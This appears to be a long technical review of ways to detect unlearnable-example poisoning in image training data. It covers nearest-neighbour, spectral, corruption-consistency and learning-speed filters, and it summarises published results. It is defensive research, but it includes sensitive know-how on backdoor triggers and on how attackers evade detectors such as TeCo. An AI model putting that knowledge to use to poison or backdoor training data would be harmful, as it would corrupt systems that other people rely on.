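In this feature space, poisoned images of the same class should lie close together. Plots in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) support this, since even the raw noise clusters by class, although the error-minimising clusters are looser than others and some points are mixed. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that it can hide separation present in the full data.

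A network trained on a mixture also learns something from the clean images. If it trains for long enough to fit nearly all the labels, both kinds of image should cluster by label, and the filter will flag almost nothing. If training stops early, the network may have learned the shortcut in the poisoned images but not yet how to classify the clean ones. The clean images would then have more neighbours with different labels, so the filter would discard them and keep the poisoned images.

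Nearest-neighbour filters have the same weakness against targeted attacks when the feature extractor is trained on the poisons. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced feature collision, found that retraining on a poison moved it back among the images of its own class in the deep layers, removing the mismatch that Deep k-NN relies on. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the victim network trains from scratch on data that includes the poisons. The poisons were distributed like clean images in feature space, and filtering did little better than guessing.

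### A clean or pretrained extractor

An extractor that was not trained on the suspect data, such as a network pretrained on a large public collection of images, is the obvious remedy, but the noise may barely change the features it computes. If so, a poisoned image would land about where its clean original would have. The filter would then flag unusual pictures at the same rate among poisoned and clean images, which gives a half total error of 50%.

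Two studies from 2026 support this, although neither tested detection. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 with some pretrained layers frozen, so training could not change them. ResNet-18 has four main blocks of layers. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | From scratch | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen |
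|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 90.54 | 93.42 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 | 64.93 | 43.15 |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25 | 45.76 | 24.83 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 79.27 | 12.41 |

Freezing the early blocks makes the autoregressive noise largely ineffective, while freezing only the late blocks doesn't weaken it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the noise's frequency. Pretrained early layers respond mainly to broad shapes and gradual changes of colour, which hold most of the energy in natural images. The noise is relatively stronger in fine detail, so less of it passes through these layers.

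They also compared the features of each clean image with those of its poisoned version. In the first two blocks of the pretrained network, the cosine similarity was above 0.98. In networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data, it fell steadily with depth. Even at a similarity of 0.98, two vectors of equal length differ by a fifth of their length, so a detector designed to look for the difference might find it. A vote among neighbours probably won't, because two different pictures of the same class usually differ by much more.

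*When Priors Backfire* found a similar effect without freezing any layers. A pretrained ResNet-18 that continued training on images with error-minimising noise reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 16.42% for one trained from scratch and 84.10% for a pretrained network on clean data. A pretrained VGG-11 reached 80.90% on the poisoned images. Replacing pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, gradually restored the protection. The noise still lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 22 points, so it can affect a pretrained network whose layers continue to train.

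Newer noise can also target pretrained networks directly. BAIT, introduced in *When Priors Backfire*, cuts the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40%. It optimises one pattern per class, so that adding the "frog" pattern to a picture of anything else makes the network predict "frog". This noise must change the features a pretrained extractor produces, but that is unlikely to help Deep k-NN. In the poisoned dataset, the frog pattern is added to pictures of frogs, so it pushes them further towards the label they already have.

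Error-maximising noise is the most promising exception. It raises the loss of an already trained network, often enough to change the predicted class. A clean extractor may therefore place the image among images of another class, as in the targeted attacks, and Deep k-NN could detect it. The same reasoning would not apply to error-minimising or autoregressive noise.

Only one published experiment appears to have tried Deep k-NN on unlearnable examples. Yu, Zheng and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own filter. Deep k-NN's half total error on CIFAR-10 averaged 38.5%, which is better than chance but too high for cleaning a dataset. They do not state which k or extractor they used. Both can change which images Deep k-NN flags, so a better-chosen version might work.

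### Other filters in feature space

Several older filters use the same features but ignore the neighbours' labels. They look for images that differ from the rest of their class, so they can flag a poisoned image even when its label is correct. Their weakness is that they assume poisoned images are a minority.

The simplest method measures the distance from each image to the centre of its class and removes a fixed share of the farthest images. In experiments by Peri and colleagues, it caught 509 of the 510 polytope poisons while also removing 9.1% of the clean images, but it caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons.

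Unlearnable examples move the class centre towards themselves. Suppose the clean and poisoned images of a class form two groups a distance d apart. At a poison ratio of 20%, the class centre is 0.8d from the middle of the poisoned group and 0.2d from the middle of the clean group, so the poisoned images are the outliers. At 60%, the distances are 0.4d and 0.6d, so the filter removes clean images first.

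Spectral signatures have the same problem. As *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) defines it, the method subtracts the class average from the features, finds the direction in which they vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The version that *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested removes the 15% of images with the highest scores. Even with a perfect ranking, it could catch at most 75% of the poison when 20% of the images are poisoned, and 25% when 60% are.

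*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) argues that a trained network amplifies any signal crucial to classification. Since a backdoor changes an image's label, the trigger should show up strongly in the features. Unlearnable noise predicts labels without changing them, so a network trained on the suspect data might also amplify it.

Activation clustering reduces the features of each class to a few dimensions (ten in the 2026 version), divides the images into two clusters and flags the smaller one. If the clusters separated clean and poisoned images perfectly, the method would make no errors when 40% of a class's images were poisoned. At 60%, it would get every image wrong because the clean cluster would be the smaller one. The 2026 version flags the smaller cluster only if its share of the class is below a set limit, which prevents some false alarms but could also let a large group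 of poisoned images through.

Local outlier factor compares the density of points around an image with the density around its neighbours, so it suits isolated anomalies. If thousands of poisoned images formed a tight cluster, the density around each would match that around its neighbours, and none would look like an outlier.

There appears to be no published test of these four methods on unlearnable examples. The nearest evidence is in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which used several outlier scores to pick the 100 least suspicious images of each CIFAR-10 class. One of the attacks it tested, the Narcissus backdoor, resembles unlearnable data in that it perturbs images without changing their labels. With 10% of the attacked class poisoned, a random selection would be 90% clean. The images picked by a spectral score were 94% clean, and those picked by distance from the average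 image of the class were 90% clean, no better than chance.

Another test used a class centre reconstructed from a network trained on the poisoned data. All 100 images closest to that centre were poisoned, even though nine in ten images in the class were clean. The network had apparently learned to represent the class by the perturbation.

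## Does testing predictions under image corruption find the poisoned images?

Testing predictions under corruption does not find the poisoned images with TeCo, the only such filter that researchers have tried. TeCo, which comes from work on backdoors, corrupts an image in several ways and measures how much the robustness of the predicted label varies between them. When Yu, Zheng and colleagues ran it on unlearnable examples in CIFAR-10, its half total error averaged 50.1%, about the same as random guessing. Two related filters, STRIP and scaled prediction consistency, flag images whose predictions are unusually stable. Apparently no one has published a test of either on unlearnable examples.

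Consistency-based filters compare the network's predictions for different versions of an image, without using its label. Unlike Deep k-NN, they can therefore detect a poisoned image that is correctly labelled, provided the network relies on the added pattern. In that case, an alteration that erases the pattern should change the prediction, and one that leaves it intact should not.

### How TeCo scores an image

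*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a method designed for someone who uses a model of unknown origin and wants to check each incoming image for a backdoor trigger. TeCo uses only the model's predicted labels and needs no clean data.

1. Record the label that the network predicts for the unaltered image.
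2. Apply one type of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5. Record the severity at which the predicted label first changes, or 6 if it never does.
3. Repeat this for all 15 types of corruption.
4. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 recorded severities.
5. Flag the image if the standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

Here is an invented example with four corruptions instead of 15.

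| Corruption | Even image | Uneven image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 1 |
| Blur | 4 | 6 |
| Fog | 3 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2.28 |

The two images withstand corruption about equally well on average, but a threshold of 1 flags only the one whose robustness varies more between corruption types. An image whose predicted label never changes under any corruption would score 0, because all its entries would be 6. An image whose predicted label changes at the lowest severity of every corruption type would also score 0, because all its entries would be 1. TeCo measures only variation between corruption types, so it cannot distinguish a very stable prediction from a very fragile one.

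The test is slow because a single image can need 75 extra predictions. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can therefore need up to 3.75 million extra predictions.

### TeCo's results on backdoors

Liu, Li and colleagues tested TeCo on seven backdoor attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training set. They used five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a traffic-sign set and two subsets of ImageNet) and four network designs. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

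TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943. Averaging the published figures the same way gives 0.852 for the next best method, which looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies, and 0.692 for STRIP. TeCo's scores also varied less between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, they ranged from 0.868 to 0.953 across all seven attacks, while the frequency method's ranged from 0.566 to 1.000.

AUROC does not indicate where to put the threshold, so a defender without labelled examples has to guess. Liu, Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1 and measured an average accuracy of only about 79%. For the convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 65% despite an AUROC of 0.969, because TeCo ranked the images almost perfectly but the threshold was in the wrong place.

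### Why a backdoor gives uneven predictions

A backdoored network has two training goals, one for clean images and one for images with the trigger. Suppose the attacker's target label is "airplane" and a picture of a dog carries the trigger. A corruption that destroys the trigger changes the prediction to "dog" at a low severity, while a corruption that spares the trigger may leave the prediction at "airplane" up to severity 5. The severity at which the prediction changes therefore varies widely across corruptions.

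Liu, Li and colleagues present this conflict between goals as speculation, but they have some experimental support for it. During training, they measured how differently the network responded to corruption on clean and triggered versions of the same images. The difference grew as the network learned the backdoor. They then added a penalty on this difference to the training to test whether an attacker could evade TeCo.

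An attacker can sometimes evade TeCo by using a penalty. For an attack with a visible patch, the strongest penalty lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.576, but it also cut the network's accuracy on clean images from 91.5% to 51.1%, which would give the attack away. For an attack with an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, a much weaker penalty lowered the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591. Clean accuracy fell by only 3 points and the trigger still worked 92% of the time. But this second evasion failed on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC stayed above 0.9.

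### Why unlearnable noise may not

In an unlearnable example, the noise and the picture support the same label. If a corruption erases the frog noise from a picture of a frog, a network that can also recognise frogs will still predict "frog".

Yu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is why TeCo failed, but they did not test it. They also don't say what data they trained TeCo's network on or which threshold they used, and both affect the result. Poisoned images are unlikely to have been markedly more even than clean ones, because TeCo would then have flagged mostly clean images and its half total error would have risen well above 50%.

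The explanation also depends on the network being able to recognise the picture, and a network trained only on poisoned images cannot. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), which proposes removing the noise by simple compression such as JPEG or conversion to greyscale, trained such networks on fully poisoned CIFAR-10. It tested them on test images with the same kind of noise, before and after compressing those images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

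| Noise | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 99.85 | 11.89 |
| Robust error-minimising | 99.97 | 20.68 |
| Autoregressive | 99.94 | 13.83 |
| Synthetic separable | 100.0 | 10.06 |
| One-pixel | 99.83 | 12.61 |

Compression changed the prediction for at least 79% of the images in every row, including autoregressive noise. So unlearnable noise can produce a very large shift in predictions. But these networks were trained on fully poisoned datasets, which contain no clean images to separate from the poisoned ones.

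### Comparing predictions before and after compression

A defender with a mixture of clean and poisoned images could still compress each training image and flag it if the prediction changes. Nobody appears to have published a test of this filter on unlearnable examples, but the accuracy of networks trained on mixtures allows a rough estimate of how well it would work.

Suppose compression erases the noise and does no other damage. Clean images then keep their predicted labels, so there are no false alarms. Without its noise, a poisoned image should be classified correctly about as often as an unseen clean image. The test misses the poisoned images that are still classified correctly, so the miss rate equals the network's accuracy on clean test images, and the half total error is half of that. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from *Image Shortcut Squeezing*.

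| Poison ratio | Test accuracy, error-minimising | Estimated half total error | Test accuracy, autoregressive | Estimated half total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.63 | 46.8 | 94.38 | 47.2 |
| 40% | 92.62 | 46.3 | 93.82 | 46.9 |
| 60% | 91.07 | 45.5 | 91.80 | 45.9 |
| 80% | 86.63 | 43.3 | 88.42 | 44.2 |
| 90% | 79.57 | 39.8 | 82.36 | 41.2 |

The filter would barely do better than chance at any ratio in the table. When a fifth of the data is clean, the network can learn what the pictures show and then get the label right without the noise.

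Real compression also damages the picture, which would add false alarms. But the damage might help the filter if it changes predictions less on clean training images, because the network had to learn those from their content. Only an experiment on a mixture of clean and poisoned images could show which effect is larger.

The choice of alteration also matters, because different alterations remove different kinds of noise. Error-minimising noise consists largely of broad colour differences, which greyscale removes. When *Image Shortcut Squeezing* compressed fully poisoned training sets, greyscale restored test accuracy to 93.01% for this noise, compared with 81.50% for JPEG. JPEG worked better on autoregressive noise because it discards the fine detail where that noise lies. It restored accuracy to about 85%, and greyscale did considerably worse. TeCo's corruptions include JPEG but not greyscale,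 so TeCo may lack the alteration best suited to error-minimising noise.

Some of the newest perturbations resist JPEG compression. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads its noise over all frequencies, and test accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of JPEG quality levels. The noise that Liu, Chen and Zhang make with a linear classifier is also among the most resistant to JPEG. If the noise survives compression, the prediction should stay the same, so comparing predictions before and after compression won't identify the poisoned images.

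Error-maximising noise might be an exception, as with Deep k-NN, because removing it could bring a clean network's prediction back to the right class. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) detects adversarial examples this way, using simplified copies of an image, and mentions JPEG as an option to explore. But it cites an experiment in which very strong JPEG compression undid at most 30% of successful adversarial examples, whose noise was twice the usual bound for unlearnable examples. A filter that relied on this effect would miss most of the poisoned images.

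### STRIP

STRIP works in the opposite direction from TeCo, flagging images whose predictions are too hard to change. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the suspect image with 100 clean images, one at a time, and feed the blends to the network. For each blend they compute the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the probability given to class i. The entropy is 0 when the network is certain, and 3.32 when it gives ten classes equal probability. A blend of a dog and a ship should leave the network unsure. If the average entropy over the 100 blends is very low, something in the suspect image is overriding whatever gets mixed in.

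In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, STRIP missed none of the triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Some later attacks were much harder to detect. In CIFAR-10 tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, STRIP's AUROC with a ResNet ranged from 0.973 to 0.283, depending on the attack.

Gao and colleagues tested a setup similar to class-wise noise, in which each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had its own trigger. STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images. But each trigger could force any image into its class, while class-wise error-minimising noise did this reliably only at very high poison ratios in Huang and colleagues' test. Blending a poisoned image equally with another image would also halve the noise, from 8 levels to 4. STRIP might therefore detect class-wise noise in heavily poisoned data, but it seems unlikely to work at low poison ratios.

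STRIP is also known to be weak against triggers that work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network with a trigger that worked on seven of the ten classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has examples of them. Unlearnable noise is even more specific because frog noise, for example, appears only on frogs, so the network is never trained to label a ship with that noise as a frog. STRIP also needs clean images to blend in, and images taken from the suspect dataset could add competing noise.

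### Scaled prediction consistency

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. An image that keeps its label in four of the five versions scores 0.8. Images with high scores are flagged, because brightening tends to change the prediction for an ordinary image, while a backdoor trigger keeps working. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged 0.928 over six attacks.

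The attack most like unlearnable noise covers the whole image with an adversarial perturbation and leaves the training labels correct. It was the hardest of the six to detect, with an AUROC of 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet. But the filter was applied to test images whose predicted class the trigger had changed, so the results do not show how it would handle an image whose noise is associated with its own class, such as a frog image with the noise used for frogs.

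Of the three filters, this one has the best chance of finding unlearnable examples, because it does not need the noise and the picture to indicate different classes. Multiplying an image's pixel values by 3 also triples the noise, from 8 levels to 24, wherever the pixels are dark enough not to hit the maximum. If the network recognises the enlarged pattern, it should keep predicting the same label at higher multipliers for a poisoned image than for a clean one. The brightness-shift test by Zhu and colleagues gives some reason to expect this, because their networks could use the noise despite a large change in brightness, although those networks had been trained on the shifted images.

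The theory behind the method is less encouraging. Guo and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of a network, that triggered images keep their label when their pixel values are scaled if they are nearly as numerous as the clean images or if the network overfits them. When the method is used to filter training data, the network has usually fitted the clean images closely too, so they may also keep their labels. A later backdoor filter, *IBD-PSC* (2024), scales the network's parameters instead of the pixels and would face the same problem.

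### Detectors that look at the pixels

Some detectors judge unlearnable images one by one, but they examine the pixels rather than test the stability of a prediction. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a small network with two convolutional layers to separate clean traffic-sign images from ones with error-minimising noise. This detector needs training images already marked as clean or poisoned, so a defender would first have to know or guess the type of noise and make examples. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-Based Unlearnable Examples* (Li et al., 2025) uses edge pixels to detect images altered by convolution.

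## Can learning speed separate poisoned from clean images?

Learning speed can separate poisoned from clean images if a network learns to use the noise well before it learns to recognise the pictures. Iterative Filtering, by Yu, Zheng and colleagues, relies on this difference. It trains a network briefly on half of the dataset, tests it on the other half and flags the images that the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, its half total error was 11.4% at a poison ratio of 20% and 1.5% at a ratio of 80%, far lower than for Deep k-NN or TeCo.

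### Do networks learn the noise first?

In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (full passes through the training data). They measured learning speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. For nearly 85% of the poisons, this happened by epoch 10. The faster the network learned a poison, the lower its peak accuracy on clean test images during training tended to be.

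Peak accuracy matters for a filter because it indicates how well the network could recognise images before it relied on the noise. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Noise on all training images | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| Region, 4 patches | 24.51 | 11.45 |
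| Region, 1,024 patches (one per pixel) | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |

Final accuracy doesn't show how quickly noise takes effect. The error-maximising noise lowered final accuracy the most, but the network was about seven times as accurate at epoch 8 as at the end of training. A filter based on learning speed would probably detect this noise less easily than error-minimising noise, although Yu, Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

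These datasets contained no clean images, so the results only compare poisons with one another. To compare poisoned images with clean ones, Yu, Zheng and colleagues mixed the two in equal numbers, trained a classifier on a random half of the mixture and tested it on the other half after every epoch. With both error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy on the unseen poisoned images reached nearly 100% within a few epochs, while accuracy on the unseen clean images rose much more slowly.

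The network had not trained on the test images, so it could not have memorised their labels. It can classify an unseen poisoned image only if it has learned something that carries over from other poisoned images.

A model trained on poisoned images does not always learn the noise before the picture. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports on a ResNet-18 trained on fully poisoned CIFAR-10. For about three epochs, its accuracy rose on both the poisoned training images and the clean test images, so it was learning from the pictures as well as the noise. Training accuracy then rose sharply while test accuracy fell. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) describes a similar change in a linear classifier with only 12 inputs and 10 outputs, whose weights first moved towards the best solution and then drifted away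 from it.

How much the network learns before this turn depends on the noise. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of poisoned networks. They found almost no useful features in networks trained on sample-wise error-minimising noise. With autoregressive noise, the best network saved during training reached 58.73% test accuracy after this retraining, compared with 35.97% for an untrained network, and the useful features appeared only in the first epochs. A network trained on autoregressive noise therefore learns useful image features around the time it learns the noise, so a filter has a smaller difference in learning speed to detect.

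When poisoned and clean images are mixed, the gap between them is also temporary, because the network has to use the picture content to fit the clean images, whereas a network trained only on poisoned images can ignore it. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, a fully trained ResNet-18 classified 83.90% of clean test images correctly even when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images were error-minimising. If a filter waits until training is complete, the network will classify most of the clean training images correctly too.

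### Iterative Filtering step by step

To maintain the gap, the method stops training early and gives separate labels to the images it classifies as clean. For a dataset with C classes, numbered 0 to C − 1, the filter adds C more, numbered C to 2C − 1. Every image starts with its original label y, which changes to y + C once the filter classifies the image as clean.

1. Split the whole dataset at random into two halves.
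2. Train a randomly initialised network with 2C outputs on one half, and stop early.
3. Test the network on the other half. If an image still has its original label y and the network predicts anything else, change the label to y + C.
4. Repeat these steps with a new split and a new network.
5. After several rounds, run a single retrieval round. Train a network with C outputs on the images that still have their original labels, and test it on all the relabelled ones. If it predicts an image's original class, give the image its original label back.
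6. Continue filtering until a round relabels no more than 2% of the dataset, which is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
7. Flag every image that still has its original label.

The update in step 3 is

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + C\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i \ \text{and}\ y_i < C\big]$$

where ŷ_i is the predicted label and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The "not equal" sign is easy to lose when software extracts the text of the algorithm, and an equals sign in its place reverses the filter. It would then move the images that the network classifies correctly, which are mostly poisoned, into the clean group. Yu, Zheng and colleagues state in prose that misclassified images move.

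The timing of the retrieval round is less clear. The pseudocode appears to run it in the first round and then set the count of moved images to zero, which would end the procedure. The prose describes retrieval after several rounds, with more filtering afterwards, and the steps above follow the prose. Anyone reimplementing the method will have to choose when to retrieve and when to stop training, because the paper gives no rule for either.

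Retrieval is necessary because filtering moves images in one direction only, so its mistakes accumulate. If each network tests half of the dataset and misclassifies 60% of the clean images it tests and 2% of the poisoned ones, each round relabels 30% of the remaining clean images and 1% of the poisoned ones. After ten rounds, only 2.8% of the clean images still have their original labels, but the filter has also wrongly relabelled 9.6% of the poisoned images. Yu, Zheng and colleagues saw these errors grow from round to round in a run with 80% error-minimising images.

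Retrieval can also bring back clean images by mistake. In the table above, a network trained only on images with sample-wise error-minimising noise reached a peak accuracy of 33.77% on clean test images. If retrieval were as accurate, it could return up to a third of the correctly relabelled images, which is a good reason to keep filtering afterwards.

The networks should start from random weights, as in the published method. Pretraining would save time, but a pretrained network already recognises much of what the pictures show, and some kinds of noise hardly affect it. It could therefore classify the clean images correctly before it had learned the noise.

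### Ten images, two rounds

This invented dataset has two classes, cat and ship. The added classes are cat-2 and ship-2. Images 1 to 5 are poisoned and images 6 to 10 are clean. A dash means the image was in the training half for that round.

| Image | Original label | Prediction, round 1 | Label after round 1 | Prediction, round 2 | Label after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, poisoned | cat | – | cat | cat | cat |
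| 2, poisoned | ship | – | ship | – | ship |
| 3, poisoned | cat | cat | cat | – | cat |
| 4, poisoned | ship | cat | ship-2 | ship | ship-2 |
| 5, poisoned | cat | – | cat | cat | cat |
| 6, clean | ship | – | ship | ship-2 | ship-2 |
| 7, clean | cat | ship | cat-2 | – | cat-2 |
| 8, clean | ship | ship | ship | – | ship |
| 9, clean | cat | – | cat | cat-2 | cat-2 |
| 10, clean | ship | cat | ship-2 | – | ship-2 |

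In round 1 the network gets images 4, 7 and 10 wrong, so all three move. Image 4 is poisoned, so moving it is a mistake. Image 8 is clean but stays because the network happens to get it right.

In round 2, the training half includes images 7 and 10 with their new labels. The network can now recognise image 6 as a ship but still misclassify it by predicting ship-2. The same happens to image 9. The network also predicts "ship" for image 4, but the filtering step cannot move an image back.

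After two rounds, the filter has missed one of the five poisoned images (image 4) and wrongly flagged one of the five clean images (image 8), so its half total error is 20%. If retrieval now returns image 4 without moving any clean images, the half total error falls to 10%. Image 8 stays wrongly flagged until a later network misclassifies it.

### Why the added classes widen the gap

In the first round, the network misclassifies a clean image only if it has not yet learned to recognise it, which becomes less likely the longer the network trains. The added classes are a second cause of misclassification for clean images, and their effect grows stronger as the network improves.

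Suppose the dataset contains r clean frogs labelled "frog-2" and u clean frogs still labelled "frog". Nothing in the pictures reliably distinguishes the two groups, so a network that recognises clean frogs perfectly should give each one a probability of r / (r + u) of being frog-2. Once r is larger than u, it should predict frog-2 for every clean frog, including those still labelled "frog". Poisoned frogs have the noise that goes with the label "frog", so the network should still classify them as "frog" and thus learn to tell clean frogs from poisoned ones.

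At the earlier 60% misclassification rate, this point comes quickly. The first round relabels 30% of the clean images and the second another 21%, for a total of 51%.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested the idea separately from the full filter. When they added clean images labelled y + C to a half-poisoned mixture, accuracy on the unseen clean images, measured against their original labels, dropped noticeably. The added images also helped separate clean images from poisoned ones in a two-dimensional plot of the network's features.

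The same reasoning works against the filter if it loses too many poisoned images. Once more than half of the poisoned frogs are labelled frog-2, the noise itself becomes evidence for frog-2, and later rounds will move the remaining poisoned frogs to that label too.

### Leaving out one component at a time

Yu, Zheng and colleagues removed early stopping, retrieval and the added classes in turn. The table shows the half total error on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Bold marks cases where the reduced filter did better than the full one.

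| Noise | Version | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | Full filter | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| | No early stopping | **3.9** | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| | No retrieval | **5.2** | 8.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| | No added classes | 15.7 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| One-pixel | Full filter | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| | No early stopping | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| | No retrieval | **4.8** | 5.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
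| | No added classes | 15.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 12.1 |

The added classes matter most. Without them, the average error roughly doubles for both kinds of noise, and the error is highest when 40% of the images are poisoned. Most images are still clean at that ratio, so the network has plenty of them from which to learn the image content.

The case for the other two components is weaker. All three bold entries are at a 40% ratio. For error-minimising noise at that ratio, early stopping raised the error from 3.9% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 88.9%. Yu, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge slightly worse results at low ratios and point out that early stopping also saves computation. Averaged over the three ratios, it improved the result for error-minimising noise by only 0.3 percentage points. They report no repeated runs, and the splits and starting weights are random, so a difference that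 small could easily be due to chance.

The ablation does not test a 20% ratio or autoregressive noise, the conditions where a defender would most want to know whether longer training helps.

### Why a small share of poison is harder to find

A rough model shows why the poison ratio matters so much. Let the training half contain n images, of which a share p is poisoned. Suppose the network has to see K_u poisoned images, counting repeats, before it can use the noise, and K_c clean images before it can recognise the pictures. Learning the noise then takes K_u / (pn) epochs, and learning the pictures takes K_c / ((1 − p)n). The network learns the noise first only if

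$$\frac{K_u}{K_c} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a ratio of 80% the right-hand side is 4, so the network could need almost four times as many examples to learn the noise as to learn the pictures and still learn the noise first. At 20% it is 0.25, so the network must learn the noise from less than a quarter as many examples as it needs for the pictures, which makes the condition 16 times as strict. Ordinary error-minimising noise can probably still meet the condition, since networks learn such noise within a few epochs, but noise that they learn more slowly may not.

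The model leaves out whatever the network learns about the pictures from the poisoned images. This seems acceptable, because *When Priors Backfire* reports that adding poisoned images to clean training data improved accuracy only slightly. Dang and colleagues' observations of the early epochs suggest that the condition is somewhat stricter, particularly when most of the data is poisoned.

Early stopping at a fixed epoch makes the problem worse. In five epochs on half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images), the network trains on poisoned images 100,000 times if 80% of the images are poisoned, but only 25,000 times if 20% are. If that is too few to learn the noise, the network misclassifies poisoned images about as often as clean ones, and the filter labels both as clean. In the ablation, longer training helped with error-minimising noise when 40% of the images were poisoned and hurt at 60% and 80%, which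 fits this explanation.

The first rounds largely determine how well the later ones work. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 poisoned and 40,000 clean images, and each round relabels as clean 5% of the remaining poisoned images and 30% of the remaining clean ones. After five rounds, about 7,740 poisoned and 6,720 clean images still have their original labels. The poisoned share has risen from 20% to 54%, which makes the noise easier to learn, and retrieval has a fair chance of recovering the 2,260 poisoned images that the filter wrongly relabelled. If each round instead relabels 30% of both kinds, the share stays at 20% however long the filter runs, and the filter ends with nearly every image labelled clean and a half total error near 50%.

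A defender could try to choose the stopping point by watching the network's features. Dang and colleagues use a score that compares the distance between classes in the last hidden layer with the spread within each class, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the noise. They rewind training at that point so that the network learns the pictures. A defender who wants to filter the data could instead stop there and test the images. Nobody appears to have tried this, and in a mixture of clean and poisoned images the score might also rise because the network is learning to classify the clean ones.

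### Clean images that are easy to learn

Iterative Filtering finds images that are easy to classify, but clean images can be easy too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks trained on coloured digits, where the colour serves as a shortcut. The networks learn the colour rapidly at the start, and the digit becomes dominant only later. Nobody added the colour to make the dataset unlearnable, but the training pattern is much the same as with poisoned images.

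The added classes could turn this into a systematic error. If most of the sevens in a clean dataset are red, an early network will probably classify red sevens correctly and misclassify the others, which then get the label 7-2. Later networks can learn that red sevens are "7" and other sevens are "7-2", so the filter would flag the red ones. Photographs have similar shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with one class. Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested no ratio below 20%, so their results don't show how many images the filter would flag in a dataset with no poison.

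## Can influence estimates identify the poisoned images?

Influence estimates probably can't identify the poisoned images when used in the usual way, to flag training images that strongly affect a particular prediction. This can find a few poisons that all serve one attack, but unlearnable examples share their shortcut with thousands of other images, so each has very little effect individually. There appears to be no published test of an influence-based filter on unlearnable images. A filter that looks for images that contribute nothing to performance on trusted clean images seems more promising.

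### What an influence function measures

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more in training. It uses gradients, which list how quickly an image's loss changes as each of the network's weights changes.

Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Giving a training image z_i a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z_i) to the average gradient, so the lowest point moves. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the average gradient changes as θ changes. To bring the gradient back to zero, θ has to move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z_i). Multiplying this shift by the test image's gradient gives the change in the test loss, which per unit of ε is

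$$I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

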